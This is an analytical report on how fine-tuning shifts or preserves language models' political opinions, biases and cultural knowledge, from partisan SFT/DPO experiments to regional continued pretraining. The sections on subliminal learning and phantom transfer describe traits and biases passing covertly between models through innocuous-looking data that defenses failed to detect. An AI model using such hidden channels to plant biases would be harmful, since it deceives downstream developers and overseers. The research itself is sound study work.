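The scoring method accounts for some of this amplification. A model that reproduced a 60–40 split perfectly, giving the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, would score 1.0 because the agreement score counts only the most probable answer. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for every path, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. Amplification largely disappeared when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, although the answers still followed the mixture.

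Opinions learned in training carried over to questions left out of it, but more weakly. Llama's agreement score was on average 35.5 points away from an even split on the party questions covered in training, and 18.8 points away on the others. For the education groups, the averages were 37.3 and 9.2 points. Making the data more lopsided than 70–30 had little further effect on the uncovered questions. Someone building a consistently Catholic or libertarian model would therefore need examples on many subjects.

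### How easily later training reverses an opinion

Many fine-tuners start from an instruct model that already leans one way. To test whether more training could cancel such a leaning, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one again on all the mixtures.

A second round of SFT removed the earlier preference in all eleven versions, which reached an even score when 40 to 60 percent of the answers in the new data were Democratic. Models kept much more of their starting preference under DPO. Balanced data left them close to where they began, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even score. When GRPO followed DPO, four of the eleven Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions did not reach an even score with any mixture.

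The team also repeated the main experiment with the instruct versions of the three models. After SFT, the agreement scores of these models differed by only 0.02 on average from those of models trained from the base versions. The starting point mattered more for DPO and GRPO. SFT is therefore the better first step for a fine-tuner who wants to replace a company's stances, and DPO, if used at all, is better applied afterward.

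The next person to modify a model can remove its new opinions just as easily. Liu and colleagues gave their finished models 40 more examples with the opposing party's answers, none of them on the questions used in the test. This reversed 20 to 39 percent of the answers that matched the model's preferred party in models with two training stages, and 25 to 84 percent in models with three. Models whose preferences had changed between stages were generally easier to reverse than models that had favored the same party throughout.

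### Opinions can pass through unrelated answers

Much community training data is generated by other models, so fine-tuned models might also pick up those models' opinions from text that has nothing to do with politics. Liu and colleagues tested this with pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models trained to favor opposite groups. Each model answered 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, which covered commonsense puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers and gave these smaller models the opinion questions.

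Students of opposed teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers, but by much less, whichever benchmark supplied the training data. The teachers' agreement scores were 62.8 points apart on average. The gap was 5.6 points for the OLMo students, 3.6 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen, or between 2 and 9 percent of the teachers' gap.

Some of the preferences that student models picked up from their teachers may come from a habit of picking certain option numbers. On the commonsense puzzles, which have two numbered options, some paired teachers differed by as much as 65 percentage points in how often they chose the first. This habit can't explain everything, since students also picked up preferences from lettered general-knowledge questions and written-out mathematics. Removing political questions from a distilled dataset therefore may not remove all of the teacher's influence, but training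 directly on opinions has a far larger effect.

### The cost to a community fine-tuner

Volunteers can easily afford to change a model's stance. Liu and colleagues made three training passes over the party dataset, which had 2,500 examples of at most 768 tokens each. At the speed of the Hermes 3 run, the same SFT on an 8-billion-parameter model would take at most about 35 minutes on one H100 chip and cost less than two dollars at $2.95 an hour.

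The models still amplified the imbalance in the opinion examples when the team mixed in five times as many general-knowledge questions. The share of each party's answers had no systematic effect on general ability. Bhatia and colleagues likewise found no loss on standard benchmarks after SFT.

Writing good examples is likely to take more effort than training on them, and both teams used corporate models to help. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to reword the survey questions. Bhatia and colleagues generated arguments for both sides of each issue with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which they chose because it rarely refused. A religious or political community that did the same would get a corporate model's version of its arguments unless members wrote or corrected the text themselves.

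### Why survey answers may overstate the change

Liu and colleagues ran a check that raises the most serious doubt about their survey experiments. They reversed the order of the answer options but kept the numbers in sequence, so that option 1 carried the text of the last option. In most cases this reversed the effect of training, so models trained on more Democratic answers gave fewer of them. The models had apparently learned which number to choose for a question at least as much as which opinion to express. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect of the training mixture, only a little for some SFT models but much more for models with further training stages.

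Ordinary instruct models have a similar weakness. When the team reversed the options for three of them, about half the answers differed from those the same models gave in other formats. A multiple-choice score can therefore change without a change in what the model would write.

The open-prompt results in *Value Drifts* avoid this problem and are better evidence that fine-tuning changes what users read. But they cover only single replies of up to 256 tokens, and the DPO experiments on opposed answers trained and tested models on the same 11 topics. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compares models' reasoning with the explanations attached to Romanian bills, criticizes research on political bias for using abstract tests designed for people instead of the tasks practitioners give models. Neither training study tested whether a new stance would last through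 a long essay, a policy draft or an extended conversation.

The largest models in both studies had 8 billion parameters, which is typical of what volunteers fine-tune, but larger models may respond differently. The training was also short and narrow. Liu and colleagues used at most 2,500 opinion examples in their main experiments, all based on surveys of Americans, and treated the most common answer in each group as the group's opinion. A model trained this way can learn that most Republicans chose a certain answer without learning why or how much Republicans disagree among themselves.

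## What a fine-tuned model keeps from its base

The opinion experiments trained models on the subjects they later tested, or on closely related ones. A community fine-tuner's examples cover far fewer subjects than people will ask about, and on the rest the model answers from what it learned before fine-tuning. The best evidence that this earlier learning varies with the base comes from an experiment that fine-tuned two bases on the same data.

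### Swapping datasets between two bases

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from logical reasoning. In anchoring, for example, a model that is first asked whether it would allocate more than 74 percent of a budget tends to propose a larger share than it otherwise would. For each of 32 biases, they compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a matching prompt that included the biasing element. They scored the difference from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias.

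The experiment used OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B as bases because their training recipes were public and their biases after fine-tuning were clearly different. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and Google had fine-tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50.

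Itzhak and colleagues then trained each base model on each dataset, using three random seeds per combination. If biases come from the fine-tuning data, models that share a dataset should have similar biases, whereas if they come from pretraining, models that share a base should.

To compare the two groupings, the team treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and calculated a silhouette score:

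s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score compares a model's average distance from the others in its own group with its average distance from the models in the other group. It approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and is 0 when they overlap completely. Grouping by base gave 0.104, by dataset 0.028, and at random 0.014. On the belief-bias measure, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive, whichever dataset they had trained on.

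The same pattern appeared in community fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which other developers had trained on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. This replication matters because Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are much more alike than OLMo and T5, which differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text.

The effect is consistent but not strong. A silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily. When the team scored individual scenarios instead of averaging them for each bias, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.066 for bases and 0.034 for datasets, both statistically significant. Chance also plays a part, since the average scores of the retrained models correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Although the 32 biases include stereotyping and favoring one's own group, most concern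 reasoning and have little to do with moral or political values.

### The argument that models spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretraining behavior when someone trains it further, a property they call elasticity. They make this argument by treating a language model as a program for compressing text.

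A model that predicts the next token well can be used to compress text well. If it gives the correct token probability p, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for that token, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Pretraining minimizes the sum of −log p, which is equivalent to minimizing the length of the compressed text.

Now suppose that a model has to compress three datasets together. D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ is the much smaller set of alignment examples, and D₃ is a still smaller set from a later fine-tuner. The best single set of probabilities is an average weighted by the size of each dataset:

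p = (p₁|D₁| + p₂|D₂| + p₃|D₃|) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Adding D₃ moves this average and makes compression worse for both D₁ and D₂. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, compression worsens faster for D₂ than for D₁ by a factor proportional to k = |D₁| / |D₂|. If D₁ is 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data and D₂ is the 390 million tokens used for Hermes 3, k would be about 38,000. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the smaller dataset as the weaker spring, which stretches further under the same force.

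The theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets at once. Fine-tuners train on them in sequence, usually without mixing in pretraining text to keep the model close to its base. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as its main theoretical limitation. The case for elasticity therefore depends mostly on their experiments.

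In the first, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on a dataset split into thirds and saved a copy after each third. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. The later copies reached a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from substantial (0.227 against 0.323) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). A later copy has already trained on all the data that shaped the earlier one, so familiarity with that data may explain some of its advantage.

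The second experiment tested what Ji and colleagues call rebound. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then leveled off, which the researchers interpret as the models approaching their pretraining behavior. Scores also fell faster at first in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

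*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the theory to explain why safety training is fragile under later fine-tuning. But a fine-tuned model, unlike a released spring, stays as it is until someone trains it again. In the rebound experiment, the further training directly targeted negative reviews and unsafe replies, so the models would probably have moved that way whatever their bases were like. Liu and colleagues' second round of SFT erased earlier opinions regardless of which party they favored, which looks more like overwriting than a return to a resting position.

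### From LIMA to later work on superficial alignment

The idea that fine-tuning leaves most of a model intact predates both studies. The 2023 paper LIMA proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. LIMA's main evidence was that fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples could bring out strong abilities.

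Later research supports part of this. Itzhak and colleagues cite two studies in which fine-tuning strengthened the base model's existing circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out a task. They also cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found fine-tuning could alter the circuits themselves, depending on how complex the task was and how well the base already performed it. "Superficial" therefore describes light fine-tuning on familiar tasks better than it describes all post-training.

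The hypothesis also concerned abilities and format more than values. A base model has been trained on arguments for and against immigration and can continue either kind of text. Training it to prefer one side may take as few examples as training it to answer politely, because neither requires new knowledge. Yet the change in what users read can be large, as the DPO results in *Value Drifts* showed.

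### Shared and separate defaults in everyday dilemmas

The defaults that fine-tuners leave alone may show up more often in ordinary advice than in answers to political questions, which are a small part of how people use models. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) presents 1,360 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a guest has to decide whether to eat a dish they dislike at a friend's dinner. Eating it respects the friend's care in cooking, while declining is more honest. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas and identified the values behind each choice, so the test partly reflects which values GPT-4 associates with each choice.

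All six models in the study favored self-expression over survival, a dimension from the World Values Survey that sets matters such as gender equality against economic and physical security. They differed on truthfulness. GPT-4-turbo tended to choose the truthful action, by 9.4 percent, while Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B tended to choose against it, by 9.7 percent. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B gave such similar results that Chiu and colleagues discussed only one of them in detail, and they did the same with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo.

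Some defaults therefore seem common to several companies' models, and others seem specific to one company's. Comparing finished models doesn't reveal where these defaults come from. Meta pretrained Llama 2 and Llama 3 separately, so their similarity may come from similar pretraining data, similar post-training or both. The dataset swap is stronger evidence of what a model keeps from its base for this reason, even though it measured something less closely related to values.

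Chiu and colleagues also tried to change GPT-4-turbo's priorities with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The prompt was ineffective, even when it clearly stated which value to put first. People who can't retrain a model may have little control over its defaults.

### How tests recognize a base

A fine-tuned model's weights and outputs usually still identify its base, even if fine-tuning has changed its opinions. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that sites such as Hugging Face have no way to verify the ancestry that uploaders declare, so tests that can detect a model's base are useful.

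One kind of test needs only the models' outputs. The tester gives two models the same large set of prompts and checks whether they predict the same next token more often than unrelated models do. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 160 derivatives, pairing each with its true base and with 15 wrong ones. The test identified 146 of the 160 true pairs (91.25 percent recall) and made one false match (99.32 percent precision).

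Such a test finds relatives but doesn't show which model came first. To find the order, Li and colleagues' own method uses the weights of a third model from the same family. Two independent fine-tunes of one parent usually move its weights in nearly unrelated directions. From either fine-tune, however, the parent and the other fine-tune lie in roughly the same direction, because the path to the other fine-tune leads back toward the parent.

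The method measures this with the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If both fine-tunes moved the weights equally far in unrelated directions, the cosine is 0 when measured from the parent and about 0.71 when measured from a child, so the model with the lower value is more likely to be the parent. On 176 models from 16 families, this rule correctly identified the parent in 95.3 percent of parent–child decisions. One version of the method found the original base in 15 of the 16 families, and another found it in all 16. The correct answers came from labels on Hugging Face, so false labels would affect these figures.

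Other tests handle longer chains of descent. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, looked for two true ancestors among 50 candidates. On models with up to 3 billion parameters, their method returned an average of 2.1 candidates and included both ancestors 96 percent of the time. Ogawa and colleagues rebuilt whole family trees using only the probabilities that models assigned to supplied text. They identified the correct parent 74 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent by chance, but needed the fine-tuning examples to do so.

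None of these results shows that related models share a viewpoint. The tests examine the geometry of the weights or how models continue ordinary text, and both can stay recognizable after fine-tuning has reversed a model's political answers. The models in each of Liu and colleagues' Llama pairs were trained to favor opposite parties, yet they are siblings by any of these standards. A missing fingerprint doesn't establish that two models are independent, either. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, note that unrelated models can hold similar knowledge because their training data overlap, and the same could be true of opinions.

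### Hidden traits that pass between relatives

A shared base can also matter when one derivative learns from another's output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favorite animal more often than before.

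Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the starting weights that teacher and student shared. If both models start with the same weights, a training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's will also tend to move its other behavior toward the teacher's. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the explanation on small models whose pretraining runs differed in controlled ways. They repeated the number experiment thousands of times with different settings and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of research models, most of them with 160 million parameters. The gains are medians among successful runs only.

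| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits transfer far more strongly between models that share a base, but some transfer occurs between models that don't. Larger models may behave differently. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for three animal preferences.

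The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many numbers fine-tuning can change. In their test of a preference for wolves, the share of a Qwen student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent at rank 32, but only to 10.3 percent at rank 512. Leaving out the system prompt used in training reduced the rank-32 result to 12.9 percent. Nief and colleagues saw no effect with Llama 3.1 or with full fine-tuning, and concluded that LoRA causes it. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they got transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia.

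Ordinary text can transfer more between models than lists of numbers can. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases from one model family to another, and none of the defenses the researchers tried reliably detected them. When Liu and colleagues distilled political leanings through unrelated answers, their Llama teachers influenced OLMo students slightly more than Llama students. The risk from a shared base is therefore greatest when a fine-tuner trains one derivative of a model on the output of another derivative of exactly the same model. Distilling from a different company's model avoids most of that risk, but the text can still pass on biases.

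### R1 1776 and the censorship in DeepSeek R1

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released *R1 1776*, a retrained version of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter reasoning model R1. According to its model card, the aim was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping the model's reasoning ability. The original R1 normally writes out its thinking before it answers, but on topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, it often skipped the thinking and gave a formulaic pro-government reply or a refusal.

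According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects, built a system to detect them in several languages, and used it to collect 40,000 user prompts. It then fine-tuned R1 on questions about these subjects paired with factual answers. In an example from eWeek, the original R1 was asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. It repeated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction. The fine-tuned version, R1 1776, gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation against American companies.

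Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the result independently in *R1dacted*. They assembled 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, excluding any that three other models flagged as unsafe. R1 gave a formulaic pro-government answer to 97.3 percent and refused the rest. R1 1776 did neither on any of the questions.

The accuracy of the new answers is less certain. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer most of the same questions, and they compared the two models' answers to 600 of them. OpenAI's o3 judged the original more factual in 62.5 percent of the comparisons, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58.2 percent. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. GPT-4.1 also judged the original closer to a reference answer from OpenAI's o3-mini-high in 69.8 percent of comparisons. These percentages are shares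 of head-to-head choices, so they don't measure how often either model was wrong. OpenAI also made both judges and the reference model, and an answer that differs from o3-mini-high's isn't necessarily biased.

Even so, the original R1 evidently had much of the information already, and Perplexity's training mainly changed whether the model would use it. The censorship probably came from DeepSeek's post-training, since another Chinese reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran it locally. QwQ-32B was much stricter on its official website, which suggests that Alibaba added further controls there.

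*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also rejects the idea that R1's censorship is a thin mask over a neutral model. It notes that other groups have reduced the censorship by editing or compressing the weights, so the behavior is part of the weights but can be changed. However, few volunteers could repeat Perplexity's approach. Naseh and colleagues consider retraining a model of this size beyond the resources of academic groups.

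Perplexity tested R1 1776 on just over 1,000 examples about sensitive subjects and also checked its mathematics and reasoning. Like the independent test, Perplexity's evaluation covered the kinds of topics it had trained the model on. Neither evaluation measured whether R1 1776 still shares the original model's outlook on subjects such as family duty, religion or economic inequality.

### Trained stances move, untrained defaults tend to stay

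Itzhak and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's biases follow those of its base, while Liu and colleagues easily reversed a model's political leaning. The two results are compatible because the training data had different purposes. Tulu-2 and Flan cover general tasks and weren't designed to change anchoring or belief bias. Liu and colleagues trained on examples containing opinions on the subjects they tested, and the effect was weaker on political questions left out of the training. R1 1776 fits this pattern, since Perplexity's data directly addressed the behavior that disappeared.

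A default counts as untrained only if none of the training examples bear on it, whatever the fine-tuner intended. General chat data can also replace some of the base model's defaults, as WildChat did in *Value Drifts*.

This explanation combines experiments on different models, none of which tested it directly. Researchers could test it with little effort using Itzhak and colleagues' design. They would fine-tune two base models on the same opinions about immigration, then compare their answers on subjects the training examples didn't cover, such as animal welfare or parental authority. If the answers still differed by base model, that would show that values persist as cognitive biases do.

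Until someone runs that test, community developers have reason to expect more influence over the subjects they train on than over others. A religious group that trains Qwen on abortion, euthanasia and marriage can probably get the positions it wants on those subjects. But when a user asks whether to take a better job far from aging parents, the model may still weigh the choice much as other Qwen derivatives do, including those made by the group's opponents.

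## Continued pretraining compared with fine-tuning for new languages and cultures

Developers adapting a model to another language, such as Japanese or Tamil, usually continue its pretraining on billions of words of new text before they fine-tune it. This text covers far more subjects than a set of opinion examples, so it might also change the defaults that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. So far, regional projects have improved models' command of a language more reliably than their knowledge of a culture, and there is little evidence that they have brought models closer to local values.

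### Choosing the text

AI Singapore, which receives funding from Singapore's National Research Foundation, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. For the version described in *SEA-LION* (2025), the team collected web pages and used a language classifier to keep those in the region's languages. It then tested different data mixtures in runs of 10 billion tokens each. For the main run of 200 billion tokens, it chose 55 percent Southeast Asian text, 25 percent English and 20 percent code.

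Other projects chose different training data. The Tokyo Institute of Technology trained Swallow, a Japanese version of Llama 2, on about 100 billion tokens, 90 percent of them Japanese, according to Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that Sailor 2, another Southeast Asian model, was trained first on 450 billion tokens in eight regional languages and English, then on higher-quality text in 13 languages, along with English instruction examples.

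LatamGPT, a project coordinated by Chile's national AI center (CENIA), collected text from 20 countries. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. A copy of the model card uploaded by the Hugging Face user StudioRose95 lists the total as about 297 billion tokens.

The newest SEA-LION models rely less on ordinary prose. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) gives the most weight to instruction data in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Vietnamese. The rest is mainly reasoning problems, code and sentences paired with English translations. This stage therefore resembles very large-scale SFT, and whoever wrote the instructions and answers strongly influences what the model learns about local life.

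### Extending the vocabulary

Llama 2's tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary that lacks many Japanese characters. It splits 猫, the character for "cat", into three tokens that each represent one byte and mean nothing on their own. Japanese text therefore takes more tokens, so it needs more compute to process and less of it fits in the model's context.

The Swallow team added 11,176 Japanese tokens to Llama 2's 32,000. Each new token needs a row of numbers in the matrix that represents tokens at the input and another in the matrix that scores possible next tokens at the output. The team started each new row at the average of the rows for the n pieces into which Llama's tokenizer had previously split that text:

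e_new = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the new rows contain about 92 million parameters, or 1.3 percent of the model. Fujii and colleagues report that the larger vocabulary made generating Japanese up to 78 percent more efficient and hurt performance only in summarization. They also report a 56.2 percent reduction in tokens, but this matches the 78 percent figure only if the token count fell to 56.2 percent of its earlier level, rather than by 56.2 percent.

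Replacing the vocabulary altogether can work too. *Large Vocabulary Size Improves Large Language Models* (2024) reports training Llama 2 7B on 100 billion tokens with a new Japanese vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The resulting model did better on Japanese commonsense questions than a version with the original vocabulary, even when the new embeddings started as random numbers. Reusing Llama's embeddings for tokens that appeared in both vocabularies improved the results further.

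AI Singapore built SEA-LION v4.8 on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and kept their tokenizer. This avoided changes to the input and output matrices, but the tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. A training sequence of 8,192 tokens therefore holds only as much Tamil as about 1,600 tokens did before. The team concluded that adding more text may bring diminishing returns in such languages.

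### Raising the learning rate and replaying old text

Developers usually finish pretraining with a very small learning rate, at which a model would learn slowly from new text. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) tests raising the rate again, which it calls "re-warming", on a small Pythia model.

Re-warming does some damage even when the training text stays the same. In an experiment in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), a model continued training on the Pile, the text collection it had already learned from, and its loss still rose by as much as 0.1. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so this rise is equivalent to a drop of about 10 percent in the typical probability. When the new text came from another collection, loss on the Pile rose by 0.35, equivalent to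 a drop of about 30 percent. Even the model that stayed on the Pile recovered slowly.

Developers can reduce this damage with a lower peak learning rate. SEA-LION v4.8 used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for its smaller model and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for its larger one, while Swallow used 10⁻⁴ for its two smaller models and half that for the largest. The SEA-LION team also skipped the usual final reduction in the rate so that the model would be easier to adjust during post-training.

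The other common protection is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new. Companies rarely release that data, so community developers use public substitutes. English made up 10 percent of Swallow's continued-pretraining data and came from a public web collection and from scientific papers in the Pile. The replayed text has to cover the skills the developer wants to keep. AMD's *Continued Pretraining* describes an early Finnish experiment that included English and code but no mathematics, and the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores fell substantially.

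According to *OpenSeal*, SeaLLM 3's developers limited forgetting differently, by training one language at a time and updating only the small subset of parameters they associated with that language.

### Restoring the ability to follow instructions

A base model still needs post-training after continued pretraining, and the LatamGPT team used SFT for this. Other teams start from an instruct model. AI Singapore built *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B* by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and the Basque research group HiTZ did the same for a version of its Latxa model. This saves work, but the project inherits Meta's post-training as well as its pretraining.

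For SEA-LION v4.8, AI Singapore combined SFT with on-policy distillation. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and a larger teacher model gives its own probabilities for each token in that answer. Training then reduces the difference between the two models, which at each position is

Σ p_student(v) × log( p_student(v) / p_teacher(v) )

summed over possible tokens v. The sum is zero when the models agree, and it grows quickly when the student favors tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. The teacher was Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. The team then merged each finished model with one of Nvidia's own post-trained models. Users of SEA-LION v4.8 therefore get a model whose behavior comes partly from Nvidia at every stage.

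### What regional projects gained and lost

The table compares scores before and after adaptation. Each project used its own tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Starting model | New tokens | Regional score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow 7B | Llama 2 7B | 100 billion | 32.0 → 39.4 | 49.0 → 44.0 |
| Swallow 70B | Llama 2 70B | 100 billion | 48.3 → 55.3 | 62.7 → 60.4 |
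| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | 150 billion | 46.9 → 51.6 | Not in the regional test |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | 33.5 billion | 49.3 → 63.4 | Not in the regional test |
| LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 297 billion | 37.6 → 39.5 | 61.5 → 45.8 |

Swallow is the clearest case because Fujii and colleagues compared only base models, so post-training can't explain the differences. Japanese scores rose steadily with the amount of training text. English scores fell, though less in the largest model. Swallow 13B scored 46.3 on the Japanese tests, while two Japanese models of the same size trained from scratch scored about 29.

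SEA-LION moved from Llama 3.1 to Google's Gemma, with further training on about 500 billion tokens, and to Qwen, with about 100 billion, before it adopted Nemotron. Its scores come from SEA-HELM, a set of tests that native speakers help write in seven regional languages. The 120-billion-parameter model improved most in Tamil (from 21.8 to 56.4) and Burmese (from 5.0 to 31.4).

Some of the larger model's improvement may reflect an unusually weak starting point. Before AI Singapore adapted it, Nemotron 3 Super did worse than the much smaller Nano in Thai, Vietnamese and Tamil. The scores also compare finished models, so they don't show how much continued pretraining contributed. For example, the team credits gains in Filipino to transfer from other languages because the pretraining mixture had no dedicated Filipino text, but the post-training data included Filipino.

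CENIA released LatamGPT's weights in June 2026 without benchmark results. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (Vladimir Araujo, 2026) compared it with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta built from the same base model. LatamGPT did slightly better on CHOCLO, CENIA's own test of 104,847 questions about Latin American culture, but scored nearly 16 points lower on a Spanish test of academic knowledge and reasoning. On school mathematics, it scored 78.8, compared with Llama's 88.8.

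Araujo says forgetting during continued pretraining is the most likely explanation for these losses, though he can't separate it from the effects of SFT. Meta's instruct model also had far more extensive post-training than most public projects can afford, so the comparison may exaggerate what LatamGPT lost. Each LatamGPT result comes from a single run.

### Fluency and cultural knowledge

A model can become much better at a language without learning much about its speakers' culture. The smaller SEA-LION v4.8 model improved from 15.5 to 53.1 at following instructions in Burmese, but its score for Burmese culture stayed at zero, no better than random guessing. In Tamil, instruction following improved while the culture score fell from 10.2 to 3.3. The 120-billion-parameter model improved on culture in all seven languages, so model size seems to matter as well as training text.

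Results for Basque are similarly split. Latxa 70B, trained from Llama 2, improved on its base by an average of 25 points. *Latxa* (2024) reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on Basque language exams but fell behind on reading comprehension and on tests that depend on knowledge. The training corpus had only 4.2 billion tokens. That may be enough to teach grammar and vocabulary, which recur constantly, but not facts about the Basque Country, each of which might appear only once or twice.

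Continued pretraining on more text can add a good deal of knowledge. On NIILC, a set of Japanese factual questions, Swallow 7B improved from 34.1 to 59.7 and Swallow 70B from 52.6 to 69.6. Many answers changed from wrong to right, and few changed the other way.

LatamGPT's gain of 1.9 points on CHOCLO is small for a corpus nearly three times as large. CHOCLO has too many questions for sampling error to explain the gain, but it comes from the same project as the model. On Trueque, a smaller test that people reviewed, LatamGPT led Llama by 54.2 to 51.6. That difference is 13 of 500 questions and could be due to chance. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a newer model with less than half as many parameters, scored 67.0 on Trueque without any regional training.

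### What fine-tuning and LoRA add

SFT is much cheaper because a fine-tuner can work with thousands of examples instead of billions of tokens. Continued pretraining of the same model may take about 2,000 times as much computing. SEA-LION v4.8 30B needed 32 Nvidia H200 chips for 114 hours, or about 3,700 chip-hours, even though it uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. LatamGPT uses all 70 billion of its parameters, and its continued pretraining would take about 125,000 H100-hours and cost roughly $370,000 at the speed of the 70-billion-parameter Hermes run.

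Pretraining a model of that size on 2 trillion tokens would take nearly seven times as many operations. *LatamGPT* (Florez, 2026) estimates that this would take 39 days on 128 H200 chips. To finish in that time, each chip would have to perform about seven times as many operations per hour as the Hermes team achieved, so the run would probably take much longer.

However, SFT seems to add little cultural knowledge. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) tested six models made for Indian users and six global ones. They could compare four of the Indian models with the instruct versions of their base models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test of customs and everyday life.

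| Regional model | Base | Indian questions | American questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra 7B | Llama 2 7B | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Airavata 7B | Llama 2 7B | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Aryabhatta 8B | Gemma 7B | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Sarvam-M 24B | Mistral 3.1 24B | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

The test has only 46 Indian questions, so a change of two or three points is about one question. Gajendra's loss is still large, and no model gained much. The choice of base model made more difference than the regional training. Sarvam-M scored far higher on these questions than the others, mainly because its Mistral base already did.

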